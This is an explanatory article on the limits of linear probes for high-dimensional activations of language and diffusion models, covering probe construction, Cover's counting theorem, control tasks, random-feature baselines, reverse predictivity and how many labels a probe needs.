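# Limits of probing high-dimensional internal representations of generative models

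## What is a probe, and what changes when activations have thousands of dimensions?

As a generative model processes an input, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called an activation. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers to detect a concept, such as whether a statement is false or whether a patch of a picture belongs to the foreground. Training the probe doesn't change the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) places probes within "concept-based interpretability", in which researchers choose a concept and then search the network for something that corresponds to it. In the opposite approach, they first take the network apart and then try to work out what each piece does.

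Activations usually have thousands of coordinates, while a researcher may have only a few hundred labelled examples for a given concept. Width can help a probe because a wide activation can hold many concepts with little overlap. But it also gives the probe many ways to fit the same training data. Whether probing gets harder as activations widen therefore depends on what the researcher wants from the probe.

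### Activations in text and image models

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of $d$ numbers for each one. After a given layer, this vector is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the attention and feed-forward blocks have added so far (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*). Because each block adds to the same vector, $d$ is the same at every layer. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) gives $d$ = 2,304 for its 2-billion-parameter model, 3,584 for the 9-billion model and 4,608 for the 27-billion model, so $d$ doubles while the parameter count grows more than tenfold. Many models with 7 to 9 billion parameters have $d$ = 4,096, including Llama-3.1-8B and, according to *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024), GLM-4-9B.

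A sentence of forty tokens gives forty vectors at each layer, so the researcher has to choose among them or combine them. A common choice is the last token, whose vector can contain information from all the earlier tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) instead averages a linear probe's score over every token.

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. In the transformer versions, each small patch of the (compressed) image serves as a token. Each activation therefore corresponds to a layer, a position in the image and a stage of denoising. In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) recorded activations from every block of four diffusion models at several noise levels and averaged the vectors over a small square on each of two objects. The widest layers of one of these models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, have 1,280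 channels. Ding also joined the two objects' vectors end to end, which doubles the length to 2,560, so the probe's input dimension $d$ depends partly on the researcher's choices.

### How researchers make a probe

Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) followed the usual steps in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*. They took 4,997 questions from Twitter that annotators had labelled as rhetorical or as requests for information, already divided into 3,200 for training, 797 for validation and 1,000 for testing. They ran each question through two language models, stored the last token's activation at every layer, and compressed the activations to the 64 directions in which they varied most. They fitted each probe's weights on the training questions, used the validation questions to choose among the probes, and measured performance on the test questions by AUROC, the chance that a random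 example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it (0.5 is guessing). The best probes came close to 0.9 in the middle layers.

Labels can also come from other models. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) used an off-the-shelf vision model to mark the foreground object in images generated by Stable Diffusion. After unsuitable images were discarded, 246 remained for training and 371 for testing. Each image supplies a label for every pixel, so the probe trained on far more than 246 labelled points, though neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

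All the linear probes below compute the same kind of score from an activation $h$,

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b,$$

and declare the concept present when $s(h) > 0$. They differ in how they choose the weights $w$.

Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, and picks the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

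where $y_i$ is 1 if example $i$ has the concept and 0 if it does not. The last term is a penalty on large weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

The max-margin classifier uses the separating hyperplane farthest from the nearest training points. With labels $t_i = \pm 1$, it minimises $\lVert w \rVert^2$ subject to $t_i (w \cdot h_i + b) \ge 1$ for every example, and the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest points is then $1/\lVert w \rVert$. A solution exists only if some hyperplane separates the training classes perfectly. The linear support vector machine relaxes the constraints by allowing violations and adding a penalty for each one to the objective.

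The difference-of-means probe needs no optimisation. Its weights are $w = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, the mean activation on inputs with the concept minus the mean on inputs without it. Setting $b = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, w \cdot (\mu_1 + \mu_0)$ puts the threshold midway between the two means. The probe ignores how the activations spread around those means.

Logistic regression and the max-margin classifier can find similar directions, even though their formulas differ. Sadeghi and Becker note that when there are fewer examples than dimensions and the classes are separable, the logistic direction approaches the max-margin direction as the regularization penalty goes to zero. Yao and colleagues found that their logistic and support-vector directions were almost identical at every layer, while the difference of means gave a different direction.

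### The linear representation hypothesis

A weighted sum is a very simple instrument, and it would be a strange choice if models arranged concepts in some tangled way. The case for it rests on the linear representation hypothesis. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of one fixed vector per concept,

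$$h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m,$$

where $z_i$ measures how strongly concept $i$ is present and $a_i$ is its direction. Linear accessibility means that for each concept there is a probe vector $b_i$ such that $b_i \cdot h$ comes within a small error of $z_i$.

If both claims hold, a linear probe is enough. It has only $d$ weights and a threshold, so it is less able than a neural network to compute the concept from other information in the activations. The model can also easily use what the probe finds, since the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of the same coordinates. The evidence for linear structure goes back to word embeddings, and Garg and colleagues credit Alain and Bengio with showing in 2016 that linear classifiers pick out objects such as cats and dogs more easily in deeper layers of vision models. Linear structure remains a hypothesis, and a concept on which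 linear probes succeed may still have structure that they miss.

The two claims also involve two different vectors, $a_i$ and $b_i$, which need not point the same way. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the concepts "cat" and "happy", to which we can add numbers. Let the activation have two coordinates, with "cat" along $(1, 0)$ and "happy" along $(0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose cats are present ($z_{\text{cat}} = 1$) or absent ($z_{\text{cat}} = 0$) equally often, and happiness, $z_{\text{happy}}$, varies independently with a standard normal distribution. With enough data, the difference of means is $(1, 0)$, the direction of "cat". Used as a detector, it gives the score $z_{\text{cat}} + 0.6\, z_{\text{happy}}$ and is right about 80% of the time. The probe $(1, -0.75)$ cancels the happiness term and is always right, but it points 37 degrees away from the direction of "cat". A logistic or max-margin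 probe with plenty of data would end up close to this second probe.

### Random directions in a wide space

The directions for "cat" and "happy" can easily overlap in two dimensions, but two unrelated directions almost never overlap much in thousands of dimensions. If we take one direction as the first coordinate axis, its cosine with a random unit vector is that vector's first coordinate. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, $1/d$. So the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.021 at $d$ = 2,304 and 0.016 at $d$ = 4,096. A typical pair of random directions in Gemma 2 2B, where $d$ = 2,304, is within about a degree of perpendicular.

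In $d$ dimensions, only $d$ directions can be exactly perpendicular, but many more can be nearly so. The cosine between two random directions exceeds $\epsilon$ in size with probability at most $2e^{-d\epsilon^2/2}$, and summing this over all pairs shows that about $e^{d\epsilon^2/4}$ directions can coexist with no cosine above $\epsilon$. For $d$ = 2,304, that is around ten billion directions at $\epsilon$ = 0.2, but at $\epsilon$ = 0.1 the same argument guarantees only about 300, fewer than the number of coordinate axes. Having more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions makes superposition possible, which is the storage of more concepts than there are dimensions.

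### Four uses of a probe

The simplest use of a probe is detection on test examples from the same source as the training examples. The AUROC near 0.9 for rhetorical questions is one such result, as are most of the figures that papers on probes report first.

Detection is harder on out-of-distribution data. When Yao and colleagues trained probes on Twitter questions and tested them on Reddit questions, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.7 and 0.8. The better of two detectors on data similar to the training set can even be the worse one on different data. Ding tried to recover the angle from which a camera views two spheres. Within the range of camera positions in the training set, a small neural network that received only measurements of the spheres and their shadows was off by 2.4 degrees on average, and a linear probe on the image generator PixArt-α was off by 4.5. Outside that range,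 the network's error rose to 63 degrees, not far from the 90 expected from random guessing, while the probe's rose to 6.5.

A researcher may instead want the concept direction itself, for instance to push the model along it. The cat example shows how the better detector can be the worse estimate of the direction, and in real activations the two can differ much more. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to tell whether the model would obey its system prompt or the user when the two conflicted. At their best layers, a difference-of-means probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81, a logistic probe 0.92, and a version of the difference of means that corrects for the spread of the data 0.97. The average absolute cosine was 0.022 between the plain and corrected difference of means, 0.069 between the plain difference of means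 and the logistic probe, and 0.296 between the logistic and corrected probes. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.012. At most one of the three probes can give the direction of the concept, and we can't tell which from their accuracies.

The last use of a probe is as evidence that the model has learned the concept, or that it relies on the concept when producing an output. A common way to check for learning is to repeat the experiment on an untrained network. Chen and colleagues measured the overlap between predicted and labelled foreground on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.85 for Stable Diffusion and at most 0.30 for a randomly initialised copy. Testing for reliance requires changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes. When Chen and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's foreground mask shifted sideways, the object in the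 finished image tended to shift too. Ding ran a comparable test on PixArt-α, where viewing direction was also easy to decode, but changing that direction inside the network by 90 or 180 degrees turned the generated view by at most 7 degrees.

### Three ways for dimension to grow

"More dimensions" can describe quite different changes, and it helps to keep them apart.

With higher-dimensional activations, a probe has more coordinates to fit using the same number of labels. The smaller of the two datasets that Yao and colleagues used has 384 training questions. A probe on the full activation of even a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 has to fit 2,304 weights and a bias, so in general infinitely many weight vectors would classify those questions perfectly. Methods that correct for the spread of the data must also estimate a covariance matrix, which has about 2.7 million distinct entries for 2,304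 coordinates. Sadeghi and Becker had fewer examples than dimensions, so their covariance matrix had no inverse, and they had to add a multiple of the identity matrix before they could use it. Adding dimensions without adding labels makes the probe's direction harder to determine, but the effect on detection is less predictable.

A model can also gain dimensions while representing the same number of concepts, which generally makes probing easier. If the concepts lie in random directions, quadrupling $d$ halves their typical overlap. If the cosine between "cat" and "happy" had been 0.02 instead of 0.6, the difference of means would have been right almost every time and would have pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the best detector.

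Finally, the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions that carry most of the activations' variance, can grow. It and $d$ can each grow without the other. For example, duplicating every coordinate of an activation doubles $d$, but a linear probe can still compute exactly the same scores. Yao and colleagues' compression to 64 directions relies on the effective dimension being small. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) uses the same idea as a check, retraining the probe on activations compressed to fewer and fewer dimensions. If accuracy barely falls, the concept was probably already in the activations and not a product of the probe's many weights.

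Effective dimension also changes what counts as a small cosine. If probes are confined to 64 equally weighted directions, the cosine between two random probes has a standard deviation of 0.125, so a cosine of 0.1 is unremarkable. In the full 2,304 dimensions, the same cosine would be nearly five standard deviations from zero. Yao and colleagues measured cosines of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 between the difference of means and their trained probes in the compressed space, far above the 0.069 that Balp-Straffon and colleagues found for a similar pair. Some of that gap may come from the compression, but the concepts and the models also differ. Comparisons between small and large models are hard to interpret for a similar reason, because $d$, the effective dimension and the set of concepts the model has learned can all change together.

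## Why does high probe accuracy prove so little in a wide representation?

A probe can reach high accuracy on a wide activation even if the model has not learned the concept, though researchers often treat high accuracy as evidence that it has. If there are fewer training examples than dimensions, a probe can fit any labels. High accuracy on new examples rules this out, but the activation may still preserve the input in a form that lets a weighted sum compute many things the model never learned. Researchers can partly distinguish these cases by comparing the results with those from untrained networks and arbitrary labels.

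### Training accuracy

Suppose a researcher labels $n$ activations, each with $d$ coordinates, as positive or negative. There are $2^n$ possible labelings. A linear probe with its threshold at zero can reproduce a labeling only if some hyperplane through the origin has all the positives on one side and all the negatives on the other. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, proved that the number of such labelings is

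$$C(n,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

The activations must be in general position, meaning that any $d$ of them (or all of them, if there are fewer than $d$) are linearly independent. *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* (Cover and Efron, 1967) traces the result to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli.

The formula gives $2n$ labelings in the plane. We can check this by turning the weight vector through a full circle. Each point changes sides twice, and each change produces a new labeling. So a line through the origin can produce six of the eight labelings of three points, and eight of the sixteen labelings of four.

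In higher dimensions, Cover adds the points one at a time. Every separable labeling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point. Such hyperplanes have one fewer degree of freedom, so $C(n,d-1)$ labelings extend in both ways. Therefore $C(n+1,d) = C(n,d) + C(n,d-1)$, and the formula follows.

When $n \le d$, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and the total is $2^n$, so hyperplanes can produce every labeling. At $n = 2d$, they can produce exactly half. The share of labelings that hyperplanes can produce equals the chance that $n-1$ tosses of a fair coin give fewer than $d$ heads, so it drops quickly once $n$ passes $2d$. When $d$ = 4,096, the share is about 98% for 8,000 examples, 50% for 8,192 and 1% for 8,400.

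A researcher with 2,000 labelled examples and a 4,096-dimensional activation is far below this range. A linear probe can classify all 2,000 correctly under the real labels, under labels from a coin toss, or under any of the other $2^{2000}$ labelings. Perfect training accuracy therefore tells the researcher nothing about the model. (A probe with a free threshold has slightly more freedom, because the threshold works like one more coordinate.)

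The theorem depends on exact separability, so directions with very little variance count as much as the others. A small effective dimension therefore doesn't limit what a probe can fit unless the researcher compresses the activations or penalises large weights. For example, compressing the activations to 64 directions would leave a probe able to fit fewer than one in $10^{30}$ of the possible labellings of the 384 training questions in Yao and colleagues' smaller dataset, so a perfect fit would be very unlikely by chance.

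Cover also showed that a perfect fit to the training data can leave the label of a new point undecided. He called a point ambiguous if hyperplanes that separate the training data can disagree about which side it falls on. With no more training examples than dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous, whether the labels are random or real. For random labels that happen to be separable, nearly every new point stays ambiguous until $n$ reaches about $2d$, and half are still ambiguous at $3d$. Cover's analysis leaves out two things that help real probes. Examples of the same class tend to lie close together, and training methods tend to choose particular hyperplanes, such as one midway between the classes. Success on new data has to come from such sources, since the training fit alone doesn't determine the answer.

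### Held-out accuracy and control tasks

A probe can't predict random labels for held-out examples better than chance. If a researcher tosses a coin for each of 1,000 sentences, a probe on a wide representation will fit the results perfectly, but it will be right about half the time on the next 1,000. High held-out accuracy therefore means that the activation and the label are related, but the model may not have computed the concept. The probe might have learned to compute it from something simpler in the activation.

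Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to measure how well a probe can do by memorising arbitrary tags. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word one of 45 grammatical tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word occurred. If they drew the adverb tag for "bank", every "bank" in the training and test sentences was tagged as an adverb. Since most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, a probe can do well on held-out text by recognising the word and remembering its arbitrary tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

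On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the arbitrary ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. It was barely more accurate on the real tags but much better at memorising words. Restricting the linear probe to ten weighted sums of the activation lowered its accuracy to 97.0% on the real tags and 64.0% on the arbitrary ones, which raised its selectivity. Dropout, then the usual method for restraining probes, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

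Control labels have to follow some pattern that recurs in the test data, such as the identity of a word. If each example had its own random label, held-out control accuracy would always be near chance, and selectivity would only restate the real accuracy. Selectivity therefore compares the probe's accuracy on the concept with its accuracy on that one pattern. A selective probe might still rely on some other pattern, so the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property.

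Low selectivity is also hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% accuracy on arbitrary part-of-speech tags. This would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test suggested that it was the most selective. The paper disputes the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. An activation that identifies the word already contains everything needed to look up its tag, even an arbitrary one. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, which accounts for both the probe's final accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it.

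### An activation has no more information than the input

A more basic objection applies to any claim that high accuracy reveals information in a model. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed that probing should estimate mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let $S$ be a sentence, $R$ the activations that a network computes from it, and $T$ a property such as the part of speech of a given word. Processing can't add information, so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$. Now suppose that the network never gives two different inputs the same activations. Then we could in principle recover $S$ from $R$, which gives $I(T;S) \le I(T;R)$, and therefore

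$$I(T;R) = I(T;S).$$

The first inequality needs no assumption, since the activations are a function of the input (for a diffusion model, the input includes the noise). The equality needs the assumption that distinct inputs produce distinct activations. Pimentel and colleagues consider this mild because two real-valued vectors are very unlikely to be identical, though they ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Their argument doesn't depend on training, so it applies equally to a network with random weights.

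If the activations always contain the same information as the sentence, a perfect probe would measure how well the sentence determines the property and nothing about the model. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers measuring information should use the most accurate probe available and not penalise it for memorising, which is a normal part of learning a language. To put the probe's accuracy in context, they compared activations from BERT, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence, with fastText vectors, which are the same wherever the word appears. In English, the part of speech had 3.61 bits of uncertainty. FastText reduced this to 0.39 bits, and BERT to 0.23. Most of the information about parts of speech that a probe could extract from BERT was therefore available from the word alone. In six of the eleven languages tested, the estimates for BERT were no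 better than those for fastText.

The argument leaves room for another purpose, which Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged: finding out how easy the information is to extract. Encrypting a message preserves its information but makes it useless to most readers. A later paper by some of the same researchers, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, measures the information that a restricted set of readers $\mathcal{V}$ can extract,

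$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R),$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the uncertainty left for the best reader in $\mathcal{V}$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear probes, a network really can make a concept more available than it was in the input. It is then natural to take a linear probe's success as a sign that the network has done so. In a wide enough activation, though, even this inference can fail.

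### Random features

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) considers a network with random weights. Each coordinate of its activation is an arbitrary nonlinear function of the input, called a random feature. A linear probe on the activation computes a weighted sum of these features, and with enough of them, such a sum can approximate any sufficiently smooth function of the input.

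Their proposition makes this precise. The input space is compact, and each random feature $\psi_\omega(x)$ comes from an independent draw of the parameters $\omega$ and never exceeds $K$ in size. The average of $\psi_\omega(x)\psi_\omega(x')$ over these draws is a continuous function of the two inputs, called the kernel. The probe has to recover $k$ quantities $z_1, \dots, z_k$ that describe the input, such as the positions of objects in a picture. Each must be a weighted average of all possible random features,

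$$z_j(x) = \int \beta_j(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)\,dP(\omega),$$

where $P$ is the distribution of the parameters and the weights $\beta_j$ have a mean square of at most $R^2$. The bound $R$ limits how complicated $z_j$ can be for this type of feature. If the number of features satisfies

$$d \ge \frac{kK^2R^2}{\epsilon\,\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ there is a linear readout whose mean squared error, summed over the $k$ quantities, is at most $\epsilon$.

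The proof constructs the readout explicitly. We draw $d$ features and replace the average over all possible features with the average over these $d$, keeping the same weights $\beta_j$. The result is right on average, and its expected squared error is at most $K^2R^2/d$ for each quantity. Adding up the $k$ errors and applying Markov's inequality gives the bound.

For one quantity with $K = 1$, $R = 3$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is 900 features, well within the width of current models. If $R$ is 30, it rises to 90,000. A simple visual property may well have a small $R$, but there is no reason to expect one for a concept such as "this statement is false", which depends on the input in a very complicated way. The proposition also guarantees only that a good readout exists. Finding it may take far more labels than a researcher has, so whether random features matter at ordinary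 widths is an empirical question.

### Linear world models

In the terms that Garg and colleagues use, random features can give a model linear accessibility without linear representation. A probe can recover the concept, yet the activation isn't a sum of concept vectors. Kutluozen and colleagues define a stronger property that random features would usually lack. Let $\tilde z$ be the chosen quantities after rescaling, so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1. An activation $f(x)$ is a linear world model of them, with residual level $\sigma^2$, if

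$$f(x) = W\tilde z(x) + \mu + \varepsilon(x), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\,\tilde z^{\top}] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2 \le \sigma^2\lVert W\rVert_F^2.$$

The term $W\tilde z$ is the part of the activation that varies linearly with the quantities, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. Since $\lVert W\rVert_F^2$ is the total variance of the linear part, $\sigma^2$ bounds the ratio of the remaining variance to the linear variance. A small $\sigma^2$ means the chosen quantities account for most of the activation's variation, whereas an ordinary probe can predict them perfectly even when they account for almost none of it.

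Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests. One of them, reverse predictivity, predicts the activation from the quantities, the reverse of what a probe does. They report both directions as $R^2$, the share of variance that a prediction explains, where 1 is perfect. Suppose an activation consists of two quantities followed by 998 unrelated coordinates, all with the same variance. The forward $R^2$ is 1, because a probe can read the first two coordinates, but the reverse $R^2$ is 0.002. If there are $r$ independent quantities, the reverse $R^2$ can't exceed the share of variance in the activation's $r$ largest principal components (the directions of greatest variance). Dividing by this ceiling makes different models easier to compare.

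Spectral concentration measures how much of each of the $r$ principal components, on average, is a linear function of the quantities, after the components are rescaled to equal variance. The out-of-distribution test trains a probe under one condition and evaluates it under another. A linear world model with small $\sigma^2$ should score near 1 on reverse predictivity and spectral concentration, and its probe should perform almost as well under the second condition as under the first.

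The tests were tried on a simulation with a known answer. Two numbers, drawn uniformly from a square, passed through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through a small neural network of width $h$. Some networks were left random, and others were trained to report the two numbers. By a width of about 100, the random network's forward $R^2$ was close to 1, as good as a trained network's, but its reverse $R^2$ levelled off near 0.2. At width 1,024, the trained networks had a reverse $R^2$ of 0.99 with a penalty on large weights and 0.78 without it. Their forward $R^2$ was 1.000 in both cases, so even trained networks with perfect probe accuracy can have different internal geometries.

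Of the three tests, only reverse predictivity clearly separated random from trained networks at every width. The other two became less useful as the random network widened. Its spectral concentration rose from 0.16 at width 4 to 0.71 at width 1,024, and at width 1,024 a probe trained on the middle of the square still scored 0.89 near the edges.

### Results on six vision transformers

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested six pretrained vision transformers, which encode an image as a vector and do not generate images. They drew 10,000 scenes, each with four people and two animals, and rendered every scene in two styles, underwater and Wild West. The probes had to recover the twelve position coordinates of the people and animals. In the table below, each cell gives the pretrained model's score, then the score of an untrained copy. The last column is the correlation between predicted and true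 positions when a probe trained on one style is tested on the other.

| Model | $d$ | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Spectral concentration | Cross-style correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S | 384 | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3-B | 768 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3-L | 1,024 | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
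| DINOv2-B | 768 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT-B | 768 | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP-B | 768 | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

Untrained networks recovered the twelve positions well above chance, and pretrained networks did better. The difference was much larger in the reverse direction, where pretraining raised the score roughly seven- to elevenfold. But the pretrained models still reached only 26% to 38% of their ceilings, which is far short of a linear world model of the positions.

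But a higher reverse score doesn't prove that a model has learned anything. Kutluozen and colleagues also probed the raw images, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 numbers). The forward $R^2$ was 0.995, higher than for any pretrained model, so the positions were linearly readable before any network had processed the images. The reverse $R^2$ was 0.166, almost the same as DINOv3-L's. On dSprites, a simpler set of images of single shapes, the untrained DINOv3-B had a reverse $R^2$ of 0.61 and the pretrained one only 0.09, although the pretrained model gave better forward predictions (0.42 against 0.16).

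Low scores also prove little, because they rule out a linear world model of the chosen quantities but not linear representation in the ordinary sense. Suppose an activation is a sum of 1,000 uncorrelated concepts along perpendicular directions. If each of the twelve tested concepts has a quarter of the variance of each untested one, their reverse $R^2$ is 25% of the ceiling and their spectral concentration is zero, even though a linear probe recovers every concept perfectly. A general-purpose model benefits from representing many things besides the twelve positions a researcher tests. Kutluozen and colleagues don't expect such models to be linear world models, and they note that the tests also give low scores to concepts that a model encodes faithfully along a curve. They left language models for future work.

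### How much evidence a comparison restores

The arguments about information and random features also apply to untrained networks, so an untrained copy of the network is a good baseline. If a concept is much easier for a probe to read after training, neither the width of the activation nor the information in the input can explain the difference.

The gap in probe accuracy between a trained network and a random one varies greatly with the concept. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo with a version that kept its word vectors but had random weights in the layers that combine words. For part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the trained first layer and 96.3% on the random version, so training those layers added less than one point. For finding the word on which another word grammatically depends, the scores were 89.7% and 79.9%. In the vision experiments, training raised DINOv3-B's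 forward $R^2$ from 0.66 to 0.91. The foreground probe on Stable Diffusion did far worse on a random copy of the model, which is stronger evidence that the probe depends on something learned in training.

The untrained baseline can improve with width, so an untrained copy of a narrow model may be too weak a baseline for a wide one. Among the three DINOv3 models, the untrained forward $R^2$ rises from 0.45 at 384 dimensions to 0.66 at 768 and 0.74 at 1,024, while the pretrained score barely changes between the second and third models. The advantage of training therefore shrinks from 0.41 to 0.25 and then to 0.17. We would expect this pattern from the random-feature proposition, though the models differ in more than width and each figure comes from a single random initialisation.

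A fair comparison also requires tuning the probe separately for each network. When Kutluozen and colleagues used the same fixed penalty on large weights for both versions of DINOv3-B, the untrained one scored only 0.33. Untrained features vary much less than pretrained ones, so a probe needs larger weights to read them, and the same penalty lowers their score more. Choosing the penalty separately by cross-validation doubled the untrained network's score to 0.66. The fixed penalty had therefore made training's contribution look more than twice as large as it was.

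Control labels can provide evidence that probe accuracy alone does not. A linear probe was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% accurate on the random version. Taken alone, this 0.3-point gap suggests that training contributed almost nothing. Control accuracy differed more, at about 65% on the trained layer and 76% on the random one. Words were harder to identify from the trained layer, so the probe there probably relied more on grammatical information and less on memorised words.

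Researchers can also design control labels to test for the shortcut that worries them most. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will make that run succeed. Copying works more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but removes any other relation between activations and labels. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Position alone therefore can't explain their accuracy, though another shortcut might.

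These comparisons cannot establish that the model uses the concept. Pimentel and colleagues (2022) built a probe with the same structure as one of BERT's attention heads, the components that move information between words. The probe extracted up to 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits about the grammatical structure of an English sentence from BERT, but did not extract a comparable amount from an untrained network. Yet they found that none of BERT's own attention heads produced a pattern that closely resembled that structure.

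## How many labelled examples does a probe need as the dimension grows?

Probes trained on a few hundred examples often classify new ones well, even in thousands of dimensions, because activations with the same label tend to lie near each other. In the simplest model of such clusters, the number of labels a probe needs grows in proportion to the dimension, and the probe needs far more labels to find the concept's direction than to detect the concept.

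### Two clusters in $d$ dimensions

Suppose the concept is present in half of all inputs. Activations with the concept are centred on $\mu$, and those without it on $-\mu$. The noise around each centre is normal, with variance 1 in every coordinate and no correlation between coordinates. The best possible probe has weights $\mu$. Each centre lies $\|\mu\|$ standard deviations from the probe's boundary, so the probe's accuracy is $\Phi(\|\mu\|)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

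A researcher doesn't know $\mu$ and has to estimate it from $n$ labelled examples, half from each class. Half the difference between the two class means has the same direction as the difference-of-means probe, and it equals

$$w = \mu + \frac{g}{\sqrt n},$$

where $g$ is a vector of $d$ independent standard normal numbers. Each coordinate of $w$ is off by only about $1/\sqrt n$, but there are $d$ of them, and their squared errors add up to about $d/n$. Since the error points in a random direction, it is almost perpendicular to $\mu$. By Pythagoras, $\|w\|^2 \approx \|\mu\|^2 + d/n$, so

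$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\|\mu\|^2 + d/n}},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the probe and the true direction. The score $w \cdot h$ of a new example with the concept has mean close to $\|\mu\|^2$ and standard deviation $\|w\|$. The probe's threshold is also slightly off, by about $1/\sqrt n$ standard deviations, which we can ignore. The accuracy is therefore

$$\Phi(\|\mu\|\cos\theta) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\sqrt{\|\mu\|^2 + d/n}}\right).$$

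For $\|\mu\| = 2$, no probe can be more than 97.7% accurate. The difference-of-means probe gets this close:

| Dimension $d$ | Labels $n$ | Accuracy | Angle from the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 100 | 72% | 73° |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 92% | 45° |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 97% | 18° |
| 8,192 | 1,000 | 87% | 55° |

With 1,000 labelled examples in 4,096 dimensions, a hyperplane can be found to fit any labelling of the training data, but this probe still classifies about 92% of new examples correctly. Doubling the dimension lowers its accuracy by five percentage points and increases the error in its direction by ten degrees.

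### Accuracy recovers before the direction

Rearranging the formula for the cosine gives the number of labels needed for a given angle,

$$n \approx \frac{d}{\|\mu\|^2\tan^2\theta}.$$

In the example with $d$ = 4,096, about 2,100 labels are enough for 95% accuracy, though the probe is still 35 degrees from the true direction. Getting within 10 degrees takes about 33,000 labels, and the extra 31,000 raise accuracy by less than three percentage points. Accuracy depends on the cosine of the angle, which is 0.95 at 18 degrees and changes very little at smaller angles.

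A researcher who only wants to detect the concept on similar data can stop labelling examples early. But the probe's accuracy isn't a reliable way to judge whether $w$ is close enough to the concept direction to push the model along it. If the angle between them is 45 degrees, half of the squared length of $w$ is noise.

Researchers can check for sampling error by training two probes on separate sets of $n$ examples. In the two-cluster model, the errors of the two probes are independent, so the cosine between the probes is about $\cos^2\theta$. With 1,000 labels each, both probes would be 92% accurate but point 60 degrees apart. Close agreement rules out a large sampling error, but not a correlated feature that shifts both probes the same way.

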